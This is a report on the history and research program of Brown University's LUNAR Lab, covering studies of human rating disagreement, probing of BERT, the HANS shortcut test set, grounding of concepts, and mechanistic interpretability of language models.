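# The LUNAR Lab at Brown University: history and research program

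## The lab's founding and its first tests of language models, 2018 to 2020

The Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab is a research group at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick started it in 2018 and still leads it. Most of its work concerns language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and the GPT models behind ChatGPT. The lab studies whether such models represent meaning, what form the representations take, and how they compare with human thought. The periods used in this report are based on the dates and subjects of the lab's publications, not on the lab's own account of its history.

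Brown's computer science faculty page, *Ellie Pavlick*, lists Pavlick as Briger Family Distinguished Associate Professor of Computer Science, associate professor of linguistics, and director of ARIA, a national research institute on AI assistants. She has held the named chair since July 2024, according to Brown CS News' *Ellie Pavlick Receives A Distinguished Named Chair* (2024). Her personal page, also titled *Ellie Pavlick*, is out of date and still gives her title as assistant professor.

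### From paraphrases to a lab

Pavlick came to computer science fairly late. According to her Brown University profile, she earned degrees in economics and saxophone performance in 2012, then a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017. With her adviser there, Chris Callison-Burch, she helped build a database that pairs 100 million English phrases with paraphrases. Her thesis, *Compositional Lexical Semantics In Natural Language Inference* (2017), started from the view that much of language understanding needs a deeper model of meaning than a program can get from counting which words occur together. BERT, which learned from raw text alone, appeared in 2018, so the lab opened just as that view could be seriously tested.

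She was not easily impressed by the systems of the time. When Brown announced her hiring, in Brown CS News' *Ellie Pavlick Joins Brown CS As Assistant Professor* (2017), she granted the field's progress on things that look like understanding but added that "the models are shallow". She spent a year at Google Research in New York before taking up the post in July 2018. (The department's 2024 notice dates her arrival to 2017, but the hiring announcement gave summer 2018 as her start, and Brown University (2018) listed her among that September's new faculty.)

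*New CS professor Pavlick seeks to unite tech, language*, an article published that autumn in the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald, names Aaron Traylor, Albert Webson and Roma Patel as three of Pavlick's first doctoral students. She hoped to make implied meaning available to computers, such as the different things a listener learns from "I'm going to Michigan" and "I'm going home" when both describe the same trip. She told the paper that an ambitious project at Google was a three-year plan, whereas an academic one only had to be finished "before I die". Webson later recalled that he and Pavlick argued over every paragraph and figure in their papers and repeated experiments with eight random seeds.

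The aims on her current page are much broader, covering concepts, reasoning, learning and generalization as well as language, in both people and machines, and what we can learn by comparing the two. In the *Community Spotlight* (2024) of Brown's Carney Institute for Brain Science, she said she had moved from computer science into linguistics, then cognitive science and increasingly neuroscience. At the institute, she works mainly with Michael Frank and Thomas Serre.

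### Is there one right answer?

Much of the early work relied on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, she must be outside and cannot be in her living room, but she may or may not have brown hair. Researchers liked the task because it seems to test understanding directly. They usually determined the correct label by asking several paid raters and taking the majority vote or the average.

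This assumes that a correct label exists and that raters who miss it are making mistakes. Pavlick had had doubts about this assumption since her doctoral years. In Stanford University's *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview with the linguist Chris Potts, she recalled checking the work of raters she was about to reject and finding she could see their point.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested the assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), a joint project with Google Research, where Kwiatkowski worked. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Raters moved an unnumbered slider to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first. Its positions were scored from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable raters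 and pairs with too few usable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

The ratings for a pair of sentences should form one bell curve if everyone sees the same answer and misses it only slightly, but two humps if people read the sentences differently. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings and fitted the rest in two ways, once with a single curve and once with a mixture of as many curves as the data supported. They then checked which fit better predicted the ten ratings, because a more flexible fit can always look good on the data used to produce it.

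Most pairs had one consensus answer, but in 20% of them a second group of ratings had more than a fifth of the mixture's weight. Raters split, for example, over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful. Where the mixture used extra curves, they also tended to improve its predictions of the unseen ratings. The researchers picked the pairs to cover many kinds of inference, so the 20% is not a rate for English in general. Still, giving each pair a single label would discard real disagreement on many test items.

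Potts gave an example in the podcast, with the premise "picture of a barbecue" and the hypothesis "picture of a machine". A rater could be unsure whether a barbecue is a machine but still pick one label, and a majority vote would hide that uncertainty. Pavlick replied that nobody meets the question in that form in real life. Someone might mention standing by the barbecue and then complain about not hearing anything next to "that machine", and the listener would either adjust their mental picture or object.

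Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether raters disagreed because they lacked context and filled the gaps differently. They collected judgments on a separate set of items in three forms: two single words, two sentences, or a full paragraph followed by a sentence. Disagreement rose with context, and the variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The researchers called this part exploratory, and some of the spread could be because longer texts are more tiring to judge. But tiredness should not create two camps, and the measure of how much a second camp improved the fit also rose between words and sentences, then stayed level.

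Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether BERT's uncertainty could represent the split among people. BERT assigns each label a probability, so it might in principle split 60–40 where people do. The researchers fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on each of the five datasets and looked only at pairs where its top answer, the published label and the new majority all agreed. The mismatch between BERT's probabilities and the human ratings, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.37, compared with the 0.03 that random variation alone would produce. How evenly BERT spread its probabilities depended largely on the dataset it was trained on, not on the particular sentence.

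"Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences" (2019) recommended scoring models against the full spread of human judgments. By 2022 Pavlick thought this was less wrong than using a single label but still not the real goal, since a model could learn to predict the spread without understanding the contexts that cause it.

### Looking for grammar inside the network

Even with reliable labels, task scores don't show what happens inside a model. To study that, the researchers needed to examine its representations, the patterns of numbers inside a network that stand for a word, a sentence or an idea. Each of BERT's layers produces a list of numbers, or vector, for every word or piece of a word. The vector for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on these vectors to find out what information they contain.

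The probing work began at a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University in 2018. Sam Bowman of New York University had proposed building better representations of whole sentences, and Pavlick and Ian Tenney of Google worked on how to evaluate them. Pavlick gives Tenney most of the credit for the resulting work. The paper has eleven authors from Google, Johns Hopkins, Swarthmore, New York University and Brown, and Pavlick listed both her Google and Brown affiliations on it.

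Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, called their method edge probing. Given the sentence "Mary pushed John", the language model processes all of it and produces a vector for each word. A probe is then trained to identify John's role (the one who gets pushed) from only the vectors for "pushed" and "John". The language model's weights stay frozen, so it cannot adapt to the test. Because the probe doesn't receive the vector for "Mary", any information it has about the rest of the sentence must come from those two vectors.

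The researchers trained probes to predict eight kinds of label. Some were grammatical, such as parts of speech, phrase types and the links between a verb and its subject. Others had more to do with meaning, such as who did what to whom, or whether two expressions refer to the same person. The researchers tested CoVe, ELMo, the first GPT and BERT, all from 2017 or 2018. To separate the effect of context from the information in the word itself, they also trained the same probe on word vectors that did not depend on the surrounding sentence.

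Context helped most with grammar. For ELMo, it raised the score on phrase types from 69.1 to 84.6 and on grammatical links from 80.4 to 93.9. (The scores are F1, which runs up to 100 and penalizes both missed and false labels.) In a test of finer meaning, which covered properties such as whether the person pushing was aware of doing it, the score on one dataset rose only from 82.1 to 83.1. Context did not improve ELMo's score on pronouns that take some reasoning to resolve, as in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy". The larger version of BERT did better on those pronouns, scoring 61.4, but with an uncertainty of about six points either way.

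The only large gain on a task about meaning was 22 points, for naming the relation between two things, such as cause and effect. But a probe that also got an unordered list of the sentence's words, and so could spot giveaways like "caused", captured more than 70% of that gain. In another control, the researchers replaced ELMo's learned weights with random ones. Most of the improvement from context vanished, so it came from training and not just from the network's design.

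Tenney then suggested probing BERT layer by layer. Older language software worked as a pipeline that first tagged parts of speech, then parsed the grammar, worked out who did what, and finally linked pronouns to names. Nobody built these stages into BERT. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether they appeared anyway, again keeping BERT frozen and training only the probes.

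The difficulty is saying at which layer a task "happens", since information spreads over many layers. They used two measures. In the first, the probe reads a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights s₀, s₁, … , s₂₄ along with the task. The weights add up to 1, and the sum

0·s₀ + 1·s₁ + 2·s₂ + … + 24·s₂₄

gives a center of gravity, the average layer on which the probe relies.

For the other measure they trained a series of probes. One saw only layer 0 (the word vectors before any context), the next saw layers 0 and 1, and so on up to all 24. Let Δ₁ be the improvement in score from adding layer 1, Δ₂ the improvement from adding layer 2, and so on. The expected layer is then

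(1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + 24·Δ₂₄) ÷ (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₄),

which is roughly the depth at which the probe first gets an example right, leaving aside the examples that need no context.

The measures gave different absolute depths. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, probably because shallow cues are enough for easy examples, while the learned weights were mainly in layers 9 to 20. The measures gave the same order, with parts of speech earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The smaller, 12-layer BERT showed the same general order. Grammatical information also tended to be concentrated in a few layers, whereas information about meaning was spread across nearly the whole network.

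This holds on average, but individual sentences could differ. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the early layers labeled Toronto as a place. Once deeper layers identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organization, the sports team, a correction that a strict pipeline could not make.

The paper became a standard picture of what BERT does, but it is easy to overinterpret. Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it. Pavlick was blunter in the 2022 interview, saying it was "not a hypothesis-driven study". She said they had looked at some graphs, noticed their nice shapes, put them in order, and found the order they would have hoped for. Everything tends to peak somewhere in the middle layers, and there are several ways to define the peak, so it was possible to find the order one wanted.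 The order could also be a correlation, with no step depending on the one before it. Pavlick did say she had come to believe the result more as later work accumulated. From 2021 the lab moved toward causal tests, in which researchers change part of a network and check whether its output changes as predicted.

### HANS and the shortcuts

Pavlick's work with Tom McCoy and Tal Linzen, both then in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins, provided good evidence as early as 2019 that a model could have grammatical information without using it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models did well at natural language inference by using simple rules of thumb.

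The sentence "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by identifying who paid whom, or just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. If the first sentence is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", all the words still match but the inference no longer holds. A model that only checks for matching words will still accept the inference.

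The researchers had reason to expect models to rely on the matching-words rule. In MNLI, the standard training set they used, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had "not" or a similar word in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them with a separate shortcut about negation.

They built the HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) test set around three such shortcuts. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. They used plain, interchangeable words (doctors, actors, judges) so that a model could not rely on which sentence sounded more likely. The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI; guessing would score 50%.

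| Shortcut | Assumption | A pair where it fails | BERT where the shortcut helps | BERT where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies anything made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
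| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The same BERT model scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. Three older types of model behaved similarly and did worse than BERT on most of the misleading cases. BERT scored 0% on sentence pairs that only swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

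The trouble with labels in the disagreement study raises the question of whether people would do better than BERT on HANS. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97%. Mechanical Turk raters averaged 76%, even after the researchers had dropped more than half of them for failing simple control questions, so the test was not easy. But the raters were about equally accurate whether the right answer was yes (75%) or no (77%), while BERT's errors nearly all came when the right answer was no, which is the pattern a shortcut would produce.

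McCoy and colleagues thought BERT could tell subjects from objects, since other work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires much the same distinction. They attributed most of its poor performance on HANS to the training data, which did little to encourage the model to use this distinction. To test this, they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to essentially 100%.

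The extra training only partly fixed the problem. When the researchers left some sentence types out of it, BERT handled some of the missing types well and failed others completely. On an outside set of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), the extra training raised accuracy on the hard cases from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Pavlick said in the Stanford University interview that this kind of fix made her squeamish, because a model may learn a special routine for artificial sentences and still process natural ones as before. She also thought HANS had been strongest as evidence when it was new, since a good score on a test means less once people train on that test or something like it.

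McCoy and colleagues had also assumed that training on MNLI does not wipe out the grammar BERT already has. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), by Amil Merchant, Elahe Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, including Ellie Pavlick, supports that assumption. They compared BERT before and after fine-tuning, partly with probes, and found no wholesale loss of linguistic information. The changes were mainly in the top layers, though training BERT to parse sentences reconfigured most of the network. Training it on MNLI seemed to involve much shallower processing.

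## Concepts, grounding and the question of meaning, 2021 to 2023

To test whether a language model represents meaning, the lab first had to decide what would count as evidence. In a 2024 Quanta Magazine interview, *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, Pavlick said that when she was starting her research program at Brown, the group decided that meaning involves concepts. In this view, someone who uses the word "apple" to mean apple needs a concept of an apple, which they have whether or not they say the word. She acknowledged that not everyone accepts this starting point.

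In the lab's usage, a concept is an internal state that stays stable across instances and plays a causal role in what the model says. Researchers should be able to find it in the network, and it should respond only to certain inputs and affect only certain outputs. Pavlick leaves its form open, so it could be a subset of the network's weights, an operation on them, or some geometric pattern. Her example in the interview, a single vector that makes a model retrieve capital cities, came from later work. Most of the lab's studies from 2021 to 2023 tested only part of this definition, and the causal part was the hardest to test.

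### Right answers to the wrong instructions

The HANS test had already shown that a model can reach right answers by a shortcut. By 2021 researchers had also begun describing tasks to models in ordinary words in a prompt, instead of fine-tuning them on thousands of labeled examples. The models often did well with few examples or none. Many took this to mean that models benefit from instructions in the way people do.

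In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this with more than 30 prompts for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts were proper instructions, such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second sentence. Misleading ones told the model to judge whether the second sentence was a paraphrase of the first, or whether the text was sports news. Others put an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes between the two sentences, or gave the sentences with no other words. A person who understood the instructions should do best with the proper ones.

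The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to GPT-3, with 175 billion. With a few examples to learn from, every model did about as well with the irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. Misleading instructions hurt only some models, and prompts with no extra words usually did much worse.

The main exception was T0++, a model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions. Without any examples, it did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind of prompt. But it still scored 78% when the prompt was "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. If it had been judging grammar, it would have scored about 53%, because all the sentences were grammatical. It scored 72% when the prompt was a remark thanking God that Middle English got rid of most inflections.

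The models were much more sensitive to the words they had to answer with. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 points lower when the meanings of "yes" and "no" were swapped, as one would expect of a model that has learned something about those words. But a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" often worked better than a proper instruction answered with "cat" or "dog", even though people quickly learn to substitute one pair of words for the other.

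Accuracy is an indirect measure of understanding, since a person could understand an instruction and ignore it. Webson and Pavlick replied that a model ignoring its prompts would do equally well with all of them, which these models did not. They left open the possibility that a prompt's wording affects which shortcuts a model takes. The models they tested are old, so the results are limited evidence of how well the models of 2026 follow instructions. But if any model, old or new, gives the same right answers after a wrong instruction, its answers after the right one don't show that it understood.

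### Four tests for a concept

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) instead looked inside the networks. They turned parts of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1998 theory of concepts into four tests. Fodor held that thoughts are built out of concepts, as "gray car" combines "gray" and "car". In programming, a unit test is a small check that one part of a program does what it should.

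The tests used five image models. Three had already been trained on large image collections, two of them with captions, and the other two started from scratch. Lovering and Pavlick made up 18 words, each for a different combination of layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for instance, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. Because the researchers had defined the words by these features, they knew which concepts a model ought to have.

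Grounding requires a model to choose its label from the features that define the word. To test this, the researchers changed one feature at a time, such as turning ovals into rectangles, and kept the sizes and positions the same. The models labeled about 98% of these images correctly. The researchers then gave each word its own color in 99% of the training images, which made color a misleading clue. Accuracy fell, but the pretrained models still labeled about 75% of images correctly when color no longer helped, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

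If concepts are stable types, "vertical" should be the same concept for ovals as for rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick trained probes to detect each feature using some of the words, then tested them on unseen words. The probes were right about 75% of the time even when they learned each feature from a single word, and did better with more varied training. Guessing would score 33% for layout or shape and 50% for outline.

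**Modularity** requires that one part of a combination can be removed without damaging the rest. To remove layout, the researchers found the direction in the model's vectors that best separated the layouts and removed that direction from the vectors. Probes could then barely detect layout, if at all, but could usually still detect shape and outline. The models largely met the requirement, though with less varied training the removal sometimes damaged the other features too.

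**Causal role.** With layout removed, a model should confuse "dax" with "slup", which differs from it only in layout, but still distinguish "dax" from "blick", which differs in shape. All five models failed this test because they still distinguished layouts far better than chance. When the researchers removed more directions, performance got worse on everything.

So the probes had found stable, mostly separable representations of the features, but the models did not seem to depend on them when choosing a label. One explanation is that a model represents "dax" as a whole alongside its parts, and uses only the whole to choose the label. In a follow-up, Lovering and Pavlick found that the parts became detectable in earlier layers than the whole. But on individual images, mistakes about the parts mostly did not predict mistakes about the whole until the last layer, and the two researchers considered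 the result inconclusive.

A model may also fail the causal test because of the removal tool. The tool removes only information that a linear classifier can read, and the researchers applied it mainly to the network's final output. A failure may therefore mean either that the model lacks the concept or that the researchers did not remove it.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied the game-playing program AlphaZero on the board game Hex. They found that AlphaZero got better at using standard patterns of pieces before probes got better at detecting those patterns in its network. They did not test for a causal link.

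### Colors without eyes

Language models learn from text and have no senses, so critics argued that they could not learn meaning without grounding, a connection between words and something outside language. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, considered the more limited possibility that text might teach a model how concepts relate to each other, so that a few examples would be enough to connect a whole set of them to the world. For example, a lost hiker who learns which way is north also knows which way is south. If someone wrongly tells the hiker that east is north, the hiker will conclude that west is south, because the reasoning depends on how the directions relate.

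For colors, they used 367 names and codes from an earlier study that Pavlick had co-authored, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* Each code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a color, so red is (255, 0, 0). The prompt listed 60 to 70 codes with their names, always including the three primary and three secondary colors, and ended with a new code for the model to name. (In the Quanta interview, Pavlick described the task in reverse, with the model producing the code.)

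Tables of color codes are all over the web, so a model could have memorized them. To test for this, Patel and Pavlick treated the three numbers in each code as a point in space and rotated the whole space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This paired "red" with some other color's code but kept the distances between colors the same. They also assigned names to codes at random, which destroyed those relations. A model that had only memorized the codes should do badly after rotation, while one that uses the relations should do about as well as before and do badly only when the names are scrambled.

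They also chose the examples in two ways. In one version, the examples were a random sample of all the colors. In the harder version, they were the six basic colors plus shades from one region, such as those near red, and the model had to name colors outside that region. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct.

| Model | Random sample: real codes | Rotated | Scrambled | New region: real codes | Rotated | Scrambled |
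|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 13 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 11 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 16 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 42 | 41 | 14 | 23 | 21 | 11 |

Only GPT-3 did at all well, and rotation barely changed its results. Its mistakes were fairly sensible, such as "wine" for dark red. When Patel and Pavlick gave it a color code without any examples, it named the color correctly only 7.3% of the time, which is more evidence against simple recall.

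Rotation doesn't rule out every shortcut. Colors with similar codes often have similar names, and partial names counted as correct, so a model could earn credit for navy blue by copying "blue" from the nearest example. But when the researchers required the full name, GPT-3 still scored 19% on the new region with real codes and 20% with rotated ones, against 8% with scrambled ones. It could not have copied these names whole, because they were not in the prompt.

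GPT-3 was less successful at combining concepts. Patel and Pavlick ran a similar experiment with compass directions, which they represented by the position of a 1 in a grid of zeros. Given examples of only north, south, east and west, GPT-3 scored 12% on directions such as northeast, about the same as guessing. It did better when the examples included some of the combined directions.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) interprets the color result as a sign that language models may represent color words in nearly the same arrangement as the colors. That is plausible, but Patel and Pavlick measured only GPT-3's answers and did not locate the arrangement inside the model. Color codes are also still text, and most of what people perceive is hard to write as three numbers. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo and colleagues (2022) used actual images instead of color codes.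 They trained a single linear map from an image model's representations to the input of a text-only language model, left the language model unchanged, and got competitive results.

### "And", "or", "roll" and "slide"

Colors are a favorable case because their relations are easy to describe in numbers. Two collaborations at Brown studied words whose relations are harder to describe that way.

Roman Feiman is a psychologist who studies how children acquire language and directs the Brown Language and Thought Lab. He and Pavlick advised Aaron Traylor, according to Traylor's website. The three studied logical words in *AND does not mean OR* (Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick, 2021). "And" and "or" fit into the same places in a sentence but make it true under different conditions, so they are a good test of whether a model can learn the meaning of language from its form.

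The researchers trained small language models from scratch on sentences of propositional logic, an artificial language built from "and", "or", "not" and simple statements. They made four sets of 100,000 training sentences. Sentences in the first set only had to be grammatical, and the second set included only sentences that could be true. In the third, each sentence was the shortest that would distinguish certain situations from others. In the fourth, each sentence was followed by text saying which of its simple statements were true. Each logical word had five interchangeable symbols, so a model that had learned the symbols' meanings should give the five symbols for "and" similar vectors, different from those for "or".

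Nearly all the models separated "not" from the rest, probably because it applies to one statement instead of joining two. In only one of the 16 combinations of model and training set did the model fully separate "and" from "or", and that model was trained on the set that explicitly stated what was true.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. The networks had fewer than 600,000 parameters, and Traylor and colleagues examined only the fixed vector for each symbol, so later layers could have represented the difference. Models that learn from images as well as text have done better. In *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language* (2023), models that answered questions about pictures had no difficulty learning "or" when "and" was missing from the training data, and learned "and" when "or" was missing. Large text models now handle some subtle uses of "or" too.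 In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) studied sentences that seem to repeat an option needlessly, as the title does, but make sense if, say, the first two countries are options for a philosophy program and the last two for mathematics. They found this effect to be robust in both people and large language models.

Chen Sun, a Brown computer scientist, worked with Pavlick on verb studies led by Dylan Ebert. Sun and Pavlick also co-advise the doctoral student Tian Yun, according to Yun's website. A photograph often can't show whether an object is rolling or sliding. In *Do Trajectories Encode Verb Meaning?*, Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2022) tested whether the object's path through space would be enough to tell.

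The researchers simulated an agent that pushed, threw and carried objects in a virtual room, and recorded the positions of the agent and object and the object's rotation 60 times a second. Online workers watched 1.5-second clips and judged whether each of 24 verbs applied. The researchers also trained a network to predict how objects would move next, using 400,000 unlabeled recordings and no words. They then trained a probe for each verb on the network's representations.

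The scores are mean average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks the clips that fit a verb above those that don't. Guessing scored 41.4%, and a simple classifier on the raw positions and rotations scored 65.3%. The same kind of classifier on the pretrained network's representations scored 76.3%, better than a network trained directly on the verb labels (72.2%). So learning to predict motion had produced distinctions that match English verbs, even though the pretraining used no English.

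The benefit of pretraining depended on the verb. "Fall" was easy to learn from the raw data, presumably because the object's height changes. Pretraining helped a good deal with "roll" and "slide". "Drop" remained hard, although people agreed about when it applied and the network had data on both the object and the agent.

In the group's next study, *Comparing Trajectory and Vision Modalities for Verb Representation*, Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2023) found that flat images worked about as well as three-dimensional paths for training networks to represent verbs. They had expected networks trained on images to miss fine distinctions between verbs. The result did not support the conclusion, suggested by the earlier work, that verbs need three-dimensional information.

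### Are the concepts really there?

All this work assumes that it makes sense to look for concepts in a network. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue in *Reify This* that interpretability, the field that tries to explain AI systems from the inside, makes the mistake of reification, or treating an abstraction as a tangible thing.

Weatherby and colleagues draw their main comparison with IQ. In the early twentieth century, psychologists gave people many tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to reduce the correlated scores to a single number. They then treated that number as a real thing in the head, called intelligence. But factor analysis will extract a common factor from almost any data, including a table of oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers. Weatherby and colleagues add that AI researchers don't agree on what internal representations are or how to find them.

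The objection has some force against probes, because they can find patterns that a network doesn't use. This may have happened with the image models that failed the causal test.

In the Quanta interview, two years before the essay, Pavlick said that arguing over whether a model has "meaning" sends the conversation in the wrong direction. She wants a precise, understandable and testable account of the behavior researchers care about. Once they have that account, she said, it is "kind of moot" whether to call what it describes "meaning" or "representation".

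This is a good answer to the charge that the lab is mistaking a word for a thing. Requiring a causal role also makes the lab's standard stricter than the one in the IQ example, since a factor can summarize test scores without causing any of them. The standard can also count against the lab's own hypotheses, as it did when the image models failed the fourth test.

This is only a partial answer. If changing part of a network changes the model's output about apples, that part might represent apples, but it might also represent fruit, roundness or something with no English name. Researchers have to test those alternatives before they can call it the concept of an apple. The disagreement about methods is also real, as Pavlick largely concedes. She told Quanta Magazine that the field still needs scientifically sound ways of finding representations, and that the necessary work of the next ten years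 would not be "very sexy".

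## Mechanisms inside language models, 2023 to 2025

Probes had shown what information a network contains, but not whether the network uses it. From 2023, the lab's researchers often started with something a model could already do, such as naming a capital city, and looked for the computation responsible. This approach, called mechanistic interpretability, depends heavily on causal interventions.

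### From Poland to Warsaw

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how models recall facts. Jack Merullo was a Brown doctoral student advised by Pavlick and Carsten Eickhoff of the University of Tübingen. The researchers gave the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium a prompt that asked for the capital of France, gave the answer Paris, and then asked for the capital of Poland.

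As the model processes a prompt, it keeps a vector for each position in the text, and every layer adds to that vector twice. Attention heads first add information from other positions, then a feed-forward network adds an update based only on what is already at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for each possible next word. Merullo and colleagues applied this conversion after every layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

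The first layers gave nonsense. From layer 15 to layer 18 the top word was "Poland", and at layer 19 it abruptly changed to "Warsaw". The feed-forward network in layer 19 had made the change by adding a single vector, which the researchers called o:

(vector that reads as "Poland") + o = (vector that reads as "Warsaw")

This resembles word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. Its best-known result is that the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen".

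If o represents "capital of", it should also work for other countries and in other texts. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts that had nothing to do with capitals, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". They then replaced the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 18 to 23 with o, the vector from the Poland prompt, because changing one layer was not enough. The model's top prediction became "Beijing".

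Across all the countries, the correct capital ranked first 21.3% of the time, and it typically rose from about tenth place to third. Vectors found in the same way succeeded in 53.5% of cases at capitalizing words, but in only 7.8% at putting verbs into the past tense. For capital cities, the intervention had no real effect about 37% of the time, perhaps because GPT-2 Medium had never properly learned some of them. It also produced some wrong cities, such as Vienna for Armenia. The vector may therefore partly favor city names in general, although that alone would not explain why it produces Beijing for China.

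A success rate of 21.3% is low, but the vector came from one prompt, and nothing in the new prompts called for a capital. Pavlick later cited this vector to Quanta Magazine as an example of a concept. It fits the lab's criterion better than anything in the 2022 study of image models, because the same internal state works in different contexts and changes the output.

The mechanism seems to be limited to one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. Merullo and colleagues also tested people's nationalities, countries' official languages and the categories that animals belong to. Many people share a nationality, and one animal can belong to several categories. On these tasks, the subject of the question did not become the top-ranked word in the middle layers, as "Poland" had. GPT-2 Medium still got more than 70% of the nationalities and languages right, so it must have other ways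 to recall facts. Word2vec-style vectors tend to fail on the same kinds of relations.

The "Poland" stage also disappeared when the prompt already contained the answer. The model could then copy "Warsaw", which attention heads can do without much help from the later feed-forward networks. The researchers checked this by removing 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. On questions about the colors of objects, accuracy fell to 1% when the model had to capitalize the answer itself, but fell by only 17% when it could copy the word unchanged.

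The pattern of subject first and answer second appeared in models of many sizes, including BLOOM. The vectors were less dependable. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the vector for capitalization worked well, but those for capital cities and past tenses had weak effects.

Later work by another group suggests one reason such arithmetic can be unreliable. A model's vector for "boat" has to record what boats are, and also that the word starts with "b" and looks like "coat". *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that word2vec-style arithmetic works only in the part of the vector that carries meaning.

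### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Tracing one takes a lot of work, and a common criticism was that each circuit explained only one narrow task. If a model had a separate circuit for everything it did, a full list of them would be no easier to understand than the model.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks that look quite different. In the first, the model must continue a text that mentions Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The answer is Matthew. Other researchers had already traced the circuit for this task in the smallest GPT-2. In the second, the text lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must name the pencil's color.

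To find the attention heads that affected the model's answer, the researchers ran GPT-2 Medium on pairs of prompts that differed slightly, such as in which object the question was about. They copied one head's output from one run into the other and measured how far the prediction moved toward the other answer. Where necessary, they held the rest of the network fixed to isolate the head's direct effect. After finding the heads that directly affected the answer, they looked for the heads that affected those, and continued backward through the network.

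| Step | Names | Colors |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated word | "Robert" | "pencil" |
| Send a signal about it | "Inhibition" heads steer later heads away from Robert | "Content gatherer" heads steer later heads toward the pencil's color |
| Copy the answer | "Mover" heads copy "Matthew" | "Mover" heads copy "blue" |

Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both. The share depends on the cutoff, here the top 2% of heads, and Merullo and colleagues say there is no settled way to measure overlap. But they also traced circuits for two other tasks, naming capitals and picking a year later than a given one. Those circuits shared at most a quarter of their components with the circuits for names and colors, so circuits for different tasks do not always overlap this much.

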